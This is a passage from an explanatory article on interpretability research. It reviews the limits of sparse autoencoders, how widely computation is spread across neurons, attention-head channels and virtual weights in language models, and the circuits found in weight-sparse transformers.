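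Allowing more active latents per token involves a trade-off. In the Gemma SAEs, the first-letter latents missed many of the right tokens when few latents were active, but were active on more of the wrong tokens when many were. When k, the number of active latents per token, is very high, an SAE can also approach the dense solutions that OpenAI found in GPT-2 Small.

Interference can also keep a latent at zero when its feature is present. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a case where a single number represents two features with opposite signs. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the number is 0.2, and the SAE gives the first feature a value of 0.2 and the second a value of 0, so it treats a strong feature as absent. The paper proves that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are so sparse that they hardly ever occur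 together. The proof leaves out the offsets and sparsity penalty of ordinary SAEs, so the result may not fully apply to them. But features present on a large share of tokens are the furthest from meeting the sparsity condition.

### Weak activations

Absorption and interference depend on whether a latent is active, but how strongly it is active also matters, because latents tend to be less specific when weakly active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents by how well the text matched the latent's supposed meaning, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all matched well, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions, and one for transit infrastructure is weakly active on instructions about which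 holes to put mechanical parts through.

Suppose the bridge latent has values of 9 and 8 on two prompts about the Golden Gate Bridge, values between 1 and 2 on four prompts about other landmarks, and 0 on four unrelated prompts. With a threshold of 0, the latent is in use on six of the ten prompts and is partly shared, but with a threshold of 5 it is in use on only two and is specific. Raising the threshold also changes what the latent appears to represent, from landmarks in general to one bridge.

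Which threshold is right depends on why the weak activations occur. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that a concept is present.
- The latent may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas.
- The SAE may separate features imperfectly, or other features may interfere.
- The researchers' description of the latent may be slightly wrong.

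If the first or second reason applies, weak activations reflect real use of the latent, and a high threshold hides it. If weak activations come from imperfect separation or interference, a threshold of zero exaggerates how widely the latent is used. Templeton and colleagues lean towards ignoring very weak activations, because setting them to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. They also note that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. These points support a threshold somewhat above zero but don't determine its value.

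### New and refined latents in wider dictionaries

If wider SAEs only split what smaller ones had already found, one could undo the splitting by merging related latents. To test whether they do, Bussmann and Leask added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller SAE already had.

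They compared the GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine was 0.7 or less, and a reconstruction latent if it was higher. They then added the latents one at a time:

| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the latent reduced the error | 628 | 281 |
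| Adding the latent increased the error | 29 | 598 |

About 43% of the larger SAE's latents were novel, and nearly all of these improved the smaller SAE. (The post's summary gives 35%, without explaining the difference.) One novel latent is active on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE is active on words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

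The reconstruction latents are less uniform. About a third of them also reduced the error, so a latent can resemble one in the smaller SAE and still add information. Leask and colleagues extended the comparison to wider SAEs and to Gemma 2 2B. They also found reconstruction latents that resemble several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. Bussmann and Leask call the cutoff of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper uses 0.4 for Gemma.

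A small dictionary therefore both merges specific features and leaves some out. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE becomes more likely than not to have a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text is roughly one divided by the number of latents that are ever active. Their largest SAE had about 12 million such latents, so concepts much rarer than one in 12 million words would usually have none. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. The SAE therefore limits the number of specific directions a sort can find, which may be far below the number in the model.

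### Different random seeds

Even two SAEs of the same size can disagree. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained top-k SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Since the latents of an SAE have no fixed order, the researchers had to match them first:

1. Compute the cosine between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other.
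2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Do this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

The second step can pair a latent with one that is not its closest counterpart. Suppose latent A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has cosines of 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total cosine of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. This hardly mattered in practice, because taking each latent's closest counterpart gave nearly the same share of matches.

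Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents, compared with only 30% for two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Both the model and the SAEs are larger in the second case, so this comparison can't separate the effects of their sizes. But in Pythia alone, smaller SAEs also shared a larger fraction of their latents, so SAE size explains at least part of the difference.

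Agreement also rose with longer training and fell when more latents could be active per token. SAEs trained with a penalty on their latent values agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this kind on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common. The 30% figure is therefore a result for one type of SAE at one size.

The share of latents found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

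Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose scored each latent by how well a model-written explanation predicted where it is active. Latents that appeared with more seeds scored higher on average, and most of the poorly matched ones had low or middling scores. But a significant fraction of the latents that appeared with only one seed scored well. One of these is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was active on fragments of longer words. A single SAE will therefore miss a number of interpretable latents.

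In this study, a "shared" latent is one that another SAE also found, whereas in a sort by prompts it is one that the model uses on many prompts. Both SAEs found a latent for percent signs, for example, which would count as specific in most sets of prompts. Conversely, a widely used latent may not reappear with another seed, like the latents partly aligned with the first principal component that Delisle and Tan found to differ between training runs.

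The study also didn't test whether the proportions of shared and specific latents depend on the seed. Two SAEs could have quite different latents and still have the same proportion of broadly shared ones, say 2%. The low overlap therefore casts more doubt on claims about individual latents than on claims about proportions.

### SAEs with an explicit hierarchy

Splitting and absorption both occur because the training objective of an ordinary SAE does not favour keeping a broad latent active alongside a narrow one. Some newer designs change the objective so that it does. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups, such as the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 24,000. Each group must reconstruct the activation on its own, and training minimises the sum of the groups' errors. If the smallest group contains a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", its error increases when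 the S latent is inactive on "short", so training penalises this absorption.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, make the hierarchy explicit by assigning most narrow latents, the children, to a broader parent. A child's value counts only if its parent is active:

final value of child = value of child if the final value of its parent is above 0, otherwise 0

As in a Matryoshka SAE, the latents up to each level must reconstruct the activation by themselves. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents that are active often or reconstruct poorly.

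Cao and colleagues compared several SAE designs with about 24,000 latents each on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had less splitting, absorption and composition than an ordinary top-k SAE. Matryoshka SAEs had slightly less composition than tree SAEs but reconstructed the activations less accurately. A third design, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, reconstructed the activations most accurately but had more splitting and absorption than the top-k SAE, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE avoids these problems.

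It is also hard to tell whether a parent and child belong together. Earlier methods used coverage, the share of a child's active tokens on which the parent is also active. A latent active on every token would have 100% coverage of all the others, and so would count as the parent of every one. Cao and colleagues found a milder case, a latent that is active on 20% of tokens and has no apparent meaning. In another case, a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", appeared to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words.

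The researchers therefore also required the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the direction of the child's concept, which they found with a linear probe. Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs. However, the team designed the tree SAE with these conditions in mind, and some of its pairs still failed them. It also had more latents that are never active than the others.

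These SAEs are useful for sorting directions because "weekday" and "Monday" can both appear in the same dictionary, each with its own count. But the designer still chooses the number and size of the levels. A tree SAE also guarantees that a parent is active at least as often as any of its children, so finding broad latents above narrow ones is not by itself evidence about the model.

### Checks on a sort

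Any sorting of features into shared and specific that relies on SAE latents should be repeated with several dictionary widths at the same layer. A latent that is specific in a wide dictionary may be one piece of a feature that is broadly shared. A test for this is to group the pieces and count the group as active whenever any member is. To find the pieces, Chanin and colleagues add latents to a probe one at a time and look for a clear jump in accuracy. In the weekday example, the group would be active on all seven prompts and each member on one. Both counts are worth reporting, because one measures how widely the group is shared and the other how specific each latent is.

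Any claim about a particular latent needs testing on SAEs trained from several seeds. Public SAEs don't always allow this. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Agreement between two of them may therefore overstate how well a result would hold up in SAEs trained from different seeds.

Classifying each latent at several activation thresholds shows whether its class depends on its weak activations. It makes sense to set the thresholds as fractions of each latent's own maximum, because typical activation sizes can differ greatly between latents. If a latent is broadly shared at a threshold of zero but specific at a tenth of its maximum, researchers should check its weak activations before labeling it shared or specific.

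The last check is **agreement with a method that uses no SAE**. A linear probe can find the prompts on which a broad latent has a gap, as it did for "short", but it needs labelled examples and a concept chosen in advance. DecodeShare needs neither. It tends to make specific features look shared, which is the opposite of the error that splitting and absorption cause in an SAE. If DecodeShare and the SAE agree about how widely the model uses a direction, these errors are unlikely to explain the agreement.

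## How spread out is computation inside an ordinary dense model?

An SAE can describe an activation with a few dozen latents even if the model needs hundreds of neurons and thousands of weights to produce it, so sparse latents are compatible with computation that is spread widely over the model. Whether the computation is spread out depends a good deal on what is counted. Researchers have counted neurons, parts of attention heads and MLPs, and single connections between features.

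### How many neurons does a latent use?

A 2023 replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on the MLP of a one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons. Each latent's decoder direction has one weight per neuron. The square of a weight, divided by the sum of all the squares, gives that neuron's share of the direction. The replication sorted latents by these shares:

| Class | Rule | Share of latents |
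|---|---|---|
| Spread over many neurons | The top ten neurons together have less than 35% | 92.1% |
| On one neuron | The top neuron has more than 35%, the next nine less than 10% | 3.9% |
| On roughly ten neurons | All others | 4.0% |

These figures exclude about 60% of the dictionary's latents, which were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and seemed to have no meaning. The 35% cutoff is also a loose test of spread. A latent with a third of its direction on ten neurons counts as spread, although the top ten would have a share of only 0.5% if the latent used all neurons equally.

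The second measure, kurtosis, shows whether a few weights are much larger than the rest. For weights that average zero, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average squared weight. Subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for normally distributed weights. Almost every latent had a higher excess kurtosis than randomly rotated directions, whose weights are close to normally distributed. If the neuron axes had no special role, the latents should resemble those random directions. Some latents reached 1,700, compared with about 2,040 for a latent on a single neuron.

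The two results are compatible. Suppose a latent has weights of equal size on 200 neurons, half of them negative, and zero weight on the other 1,848. Its top ten neurons have a 5% share, so it is spread over many neurons. Its excess kurtosis is 2,048/200 − 3, or about 7.2, so its weights are not those of a random direction. The neuron basis is therefore privileged, meaning the axes affect how the model arranges its features, even though few features have a neuron to themselves.

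The 92% may be too high. SAE training could add small, meaningless weights to a direction that really uses only a few neurons. The MLP's output matrix also reduces 2,048 numbers to 512, so three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space can't affect anything later in the model. The latents have considerable weight in those dimensions. Still, spread did not seem to make latents meaningless, since six of the first eight examined were interpretable, including some that used many neurons.

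Starting from a task instead of a latent gives a different impression. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. On questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes a related claim, "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". (A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation.)

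These findings don't contradict the replication, because a latent can have weight on a thousand neurons while only a few dozen of them affect one task. They do suggest that counting a latent's weights overstates how many neurons are needed to explain a behaviour, though 100 neurons is still a lot for choosing between "is" and "are".

### How can single neurons compute a feature spread over many?

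An MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so when a feature is spread over n neurons, each neuron receives only a small part of it. Any smooth curve is almost a straight line over a small range, so it might seem that the MLP could do nothing non-linear with such a feature.

To see how large this problem is, take an MLP with 100 neurons that use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. One feature lies on a single neuron. Another has a weight of 0.1 on all 100, which also gives a direction of length one. We feed in a feature with strength x, apply GELU to every neuron, and read the result along the feature's own direction:

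| Feature | Strength x | Input to each neuron it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| On one neuron | −1 | −1 | −0.16 |
| Spread over 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Spread over 100 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.46 |
| Spread over 100 | 10 | 1 | 8.41 |
| Spread over 100 | −10 | −1 | −1.59 |

On one neuron, GELU lets the positive value through and suppresses most of the negative one. When the feature is spread over 100 neurons, the outputs for the positive and negative values are nearly equal in size, so the MLP does little more than halve the input. Making the input ten times as large restores the original behaviour, with every output multiplied by ten.

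The result for a feature spread over n neurons is √n × GELU(x/√n), so its strength has to grow by a factor of √n, here √100 = 10. The factor is √n rather than n because a direction of length one has weights of 1/√n. A ReLU with no offset wouldn't need the larger input, because it bends sharply at zero at any scale. With an offset, the size of the input matters again.

Because the inputs are larger, spreading features over many neurons works only if few features are active at once. Suppose 25 other features, spread over the same 100 neurons with varying signs, are active at strength 10. Each adds 1 or −1 to every neuron, and the sum is typically about 5 in size. Adding another 1 will then rarely move a neuron across the bend in its activation function, so the response to any one feature becomes almost linear.

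The signs of a feature's weights also matter, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. If half the weights are positive and half are negative, the result along the feature's own direction is x/2 for any input strength x. Weights that mostly share a sign avoid this, but most of the nearly perpendicular directions in a large space have balanced signs. The model can also read the result along a different direction, so this restricts the simplest scheme, not MLPs in general.

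In a small simulation with 100 neurons, spreading each feature over more neurons increased the number of nearly perpendicular directions that could fit, but reduced how many could be active at once before the response became roughly linear. Superposition in the residual stream involves the same trade-off.

### Singular directions in heads and MLPs

Attention heads have no neurons, so one needs another way to divide them up. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix M into a sum of simple parts:

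M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far its input points along one direction, u, multiplies that number by the singular value σ, and writes the result along another direction, v. The u's are all at right angles to each other, as are the v's, so each part acts as a separate channel.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to every head and MLP in GPT-2 Small. A head has one matrix that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. These have 64 and 65 channels respectively. To find the channels a task needs, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained a mask:

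1. Multiply every singular value by a number m between 0 and 1.
2. In the copying matrices and the MLPs, fill in whatever the mask removes with the value from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different correct answer.
3. Adjust the mask to minimise KL(original output, masked output) + λ × (sum of all m).

The KL divergence in step 3 measures how far the masked model's probabilities are from the original ones, and the second term pushes each m towards zero. Because of step 2, a channel with m = 0 still has a plausible value, but that value carries information about the wrong prompt.

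The team tested three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" and should continue with "Jerry". In the pronoun task, the model has to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In "greater than", it has to complete a year so that the year is later than one mentioned before it.

| Task | Channels kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
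|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |

The masks preserve performance well on the pronoun task, but accuracy drops nine points on indirect objects. On "greater than", the exact match is only 33%. This figure may understate performance, because many years are correct and the masked model could choose a different valid one. Without an accuracy figure, though, the claim that pruning has minimal impact on this task is unsupported.

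GPT-2 Small has roughly 37,000 of these channels, so 3% is more than 1,000 and 9% is more than 3,000, which makes the computation less compact than the percentages suggest. Keeping these subsets reproduced the model's output much better than keeping the channels with the largest singular values or a random selection.

### Several functions in one head

Earlier research on indirect objects had identified head 6 in layer 9 as a "name mover", which attends to names and copies them. Ahmad and colleagues found that its channels behave differently from each other. Channel 7 separates names (average value 3.5) from actions such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.4). Channel 28 has high values on names and tends to be stronger at the first mention. For "Kevin", it falls from 5.2 to 2.1 at the second. Channel 1 is 20 to 25 times larger on the first token of the text than on any other.

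One head can therefore serve several functions, and some may be used more widely than others. Channels that pick out the first token also occur in other heads and layers, whatever the task, so if we count whole heads, we might classify this head as broadly shared because of channel 1 alone.

The labels for the individual channels are less certain. They come from prompts in which nearly everything of interest is a name or an action, so a channel for names would look the same as a channel for people who take part in events. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established what each channel causes. They did test the gender channels in the pronoun task by replacing each channel's value with its average for the opposite gender. This reversed nearly all of the model's predictions, but only when they also multiplied the singular values by a large factor. The channels can therefore control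 the pronoun, but they may not determine it alone at their normal strength.

### When do singular vectors match features?

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, so, like DecodeShare, it can mix up features that are not perpendicular. But there is reason to expect better results here, because SVD works on the model's weights, which training may arrange around the features a head uses.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested whether singular vectors match features in a small network where the features were known. They added an attention head to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and trained it to attend from one token to another whenever the first contained feature A and the second contained feature B. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, the trained head had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors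 matched A and B. These two features also became perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such feature pairs, the singular vectors matched all 40 paired features.

The researchers proved that the match is exact for a single pair if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. Real features are spread unevenly, but when they made the toy features about as uneven as GPT-2's, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. The match becomes less reliable when a head needs more features than it has dimensions, because the less important features then share a singular vector.

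In real language models nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the match. A head's attention score for two tokens r and s is a sum with one term per channel:

score = (r·u₁)σ₁(v₁·s) + (r·u₂)σ₂(v₂·s) + …

If the singular vectors match features, only channels whose features are present should contribute much to an attention score. In the Pythia-160M heads that earlier work had linked to indirect objects, one to four channels were typically enough to account for the difference between an attended token's score and the average for the other tokens. This number fell during training, and the largest contributions often came from channels with some of the smallest singular values. Results were similar for most of the GPT-2 heads tested.

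The count makes the contributions look somewhat more concentrated than they are, because it stops as soon as the largest positive terms reach the total. If the terms are 3, 1, −1 and −1, the total is 2 and one channel is "enough", although the other three are not negligible. A separate measure that includes all the terms also showed that the contributions were concentrated in a few channels. This concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random, so it is a real property of these axes. It is still indirect evidence about features, and some heads showed much less of it.

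### Does the model treat feature directions as special?

Probes, SAEs and SVD all produce directions that researchers find convenient, but that doesn't show that the model responds differently to these directions than to others. In theory, it should, because a model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the interference between them while still responding to real features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change along a mixture of several.

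Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They relied on activation plateaus, the earlier finding that small changes to an activation have almost no effect on later layers. Their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B went as follows:

1. Take the activation of the last token at layer 2 for 30 short texts.
2. Rotate it by an angle α towards a direction, without changing its length.
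3. Measure how far this moves the activation at the second-to-last layer, and take the median over the texts.
4. Increase α until the effect exceeds a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle.
5. Repeat for two directions separately and for mixtures of them.

If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions, and φ sets the mixture, from 0° for only the first direction to 90° for only the second, the researchers fit the exponent p in

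(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

At p = 2, only the overall size of the change matters, after allowing for the sensitivity of each direction. If p is greater than 2, mixtures have to go further than single directions before the plateau breaks. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a sin α that is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, which gives the last column of this table:

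| Type of direction | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |

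A contrastive direction is the average difference between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 contrastive directions cover natural languages, programming languages and concepts such as gender and tense. MELBO searches without labels for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The differences between random texts are the best control because they are built in the same way as the contrastive directions, but from pairs of texts that have nothing in common.

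The effect is small but consistent. For contrastive directions, average p was between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and a range of layers, thresholds and texts. It fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. If the contrastive directions only approximate a language model's own features, the language model results may also understate the effect for those features. But the toy network is very different from a language model, so its values don't reliably indicate how large the effect would be.

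The result bears on superposition, which requires more special directions than the space has dimensions. If p were 2, the response would depend on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so the number of special directions would be limited to that. A p above 2 removes the limit but does not show that the model exceeds it. The experiment tested a few dozen directions of each type, in a space with thousands of dimensions. A network with no superposition, in which each feature has its own threshold, could also produce a p above 2.

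Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness unrelated to interference, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones. When they searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p may be necessary for a feature but isn't sufficient.

It is also unclear whether directions that are special in this sense tend to be rarely used. The test used the 33 SAE latents that were most active on a sample of web text, which probably include dense latents. If so, some broadly shared directions may be special as well. Repeating the test separately for dense and rare latents would show whether p depends on how often the model uses a direction.

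### Connections with no function

Knowing all of a model's features would not let someone simply read its computation from the weights. Multiplying the matrices between two features gives the strength of their direct connection, called a virtual weight. If features share dimensions, some of these connections exist only because the feature directions overlap. Anthropic researchers call such weights interference weights.

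Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees, and should copy each feature to its own output. The three connections that do this each have a weight of 1. The six connections from features to other features' outputs have no function, but each has a weight of cos 120° = −0.5. If only the first feature is present, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the last two into 0. If the first two are present, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. The extra connections do little harm if features rarely occur together, so removing them would barely reduce the training loss.

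*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) defines interference in two ways. The first definition is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights of a larger model that doesn't need to compress its features. The second counts a connection as interference if ablating it doesn't raise the loss. Applying either definition to every connection in a large model would take too much compute, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features.

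In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were similar across two training runs with different random seeds, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a harder example with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. Olah and colleagues also tried criteria that are easier to compute, such as a connection's average effect, and found them promising for keeping the weights that matter most to the loss. They call the work very preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in it.

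### Interference weights in a trained language model

A follow-up looked for the same thing in a real, if tiny, language model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder. Writing out all the connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights. The researchers measured two properties of a weight:

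- **Effectiveness** is how much the model's output probabilities change without the weight.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises when one ablates it. A harmful weight has a negative value.

In one example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It persists because other parts of the model outweigh it, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second. An imperfect dictionary of latents can't explain the "utions" weight, because it connects a token directly to an output without passing through the transcoder.

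Large weights can be misleading in another way. One latent is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second path through attention almost exactly cancels the effect of these weights, leaving a roughly constant offset. In other cases, weight size is a good guide. For example, the largest weights of a latent for Chinese text favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

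Effectiveness doesn't completely separate useful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights in a sample were all helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. For example, a latent for the ends of French words had harmful connections among its more effective ones.

The team then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The loss, measured in nats, was about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

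In a random sample of weights, 48% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these averages could be positive by chance, but Turner and colleagues report that tens of per cent remain when only clear cases are counted. But the top 2.4% of weights account for an estimated 90% of total helpfulness, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. Even so, 2.4% of the 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

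For this model and this choice of latents, interference explains only part of why the computation looks spread out. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remaining density comes mostly from the latents they used, since the same computation can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. For example, thousands of connections from word endings to word beginnings might reduce to a single connection between two broader categories. This is a conjecture, and the evidence comes from a one-layer model whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Instead of searching for a better basis, other researchers train models whose weights are mostly zero from the start, which can produce smaller circuits.

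## What changes when a model is trained to be sparse?

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream, so the model can spread a feature widely. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections during training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). If the resulting models compute in a few steps that people can follow, then predicting text doesn't require computation as spread out as that of dense models. It is harder to say what the sparse models reveal about dense ones.

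### Training with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training update, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The share of weights kept started at 100% and fell during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activation entries wherever a module reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back.

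When a model is trained so that most of its weights are zero, each neuron has only a few connections. A neuron would need ten of them to read a concept spread over ten entries of the residual stream, so training favours giving the concept its own entry. The axes of the residual stream also matter in a way they don't in a dense model, because rotating them would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

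These weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because the fastest circuits on a GPU multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros don't speed them up. The team doesn't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

The post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that this drawback should be justified by certainty that the interactions are sparse and include no interference weights. The interactions are certain to be sparse, but the absence of interference is less certain, because Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

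### How much smaller are the circuits?

To measure how compact the computation is, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable is a set or a string.

A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a single entry of the residual stream at the point where a module reads or writes it. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The team found a circuit for each task as follows:

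1. Give every node a switch that is on or off for all prompts and all tokens.
2. Wherever a switch is off, replace the node's activation with its average over the training text.
3. Adjust the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

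The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text, and the ratio was roughly the same for other target losses. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

The main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. Suppose a circuit has ten residual-stream entries and ten neurons that read them. It would have 100 edges in a dense model but only 20 in a sparse model with two connections per neuron, so it would count as five times smaller even though the nodes are the same. Some of the 16-fold difference in circuit size may therefore come from measuring size by counting edges.

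A replication suggests that the definition isn't the whole explanation. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories, pruned them on three language tasks, and counted nodes instead. On two of the tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

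### A circuit for closing strings

Gao and colleagues put about a day of work into understanding each of three circuits. The simplest, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best.

- **Detection.** In the first MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
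- **Copying.** In layer 10, a head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the type of mark to the current position, where this raises the score of the matching closing mark.

A constant appears to be a good but inexact approximation of the head's query. When the team fixed the query at one value on all of the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

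The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and two attention channels. The other 32 may serve other purposes, so understanding the circuit doesn't mean understanding everything its parts do. When the team examined the nodes across all the training text, only some had exactly one meaning.

### Do the pruned circuits match the original computation?

A small circuit that solves a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori illustrated this with a nonsense task: continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took a smaller circuit, of about 10 nodes.

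Some nodes also changed meaning when the rest of the network was pruned. For example, one node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model.

The most telling experiment used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". If the two people always differ in gender, the model can choose the right pronoun by either matching the gender of the first name or taking the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on same-gender pairs, so it couldn't have relied on the second method. Drori pruned the model 100 times on mixed-gender pairs with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near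 zero on same-gender pairs.

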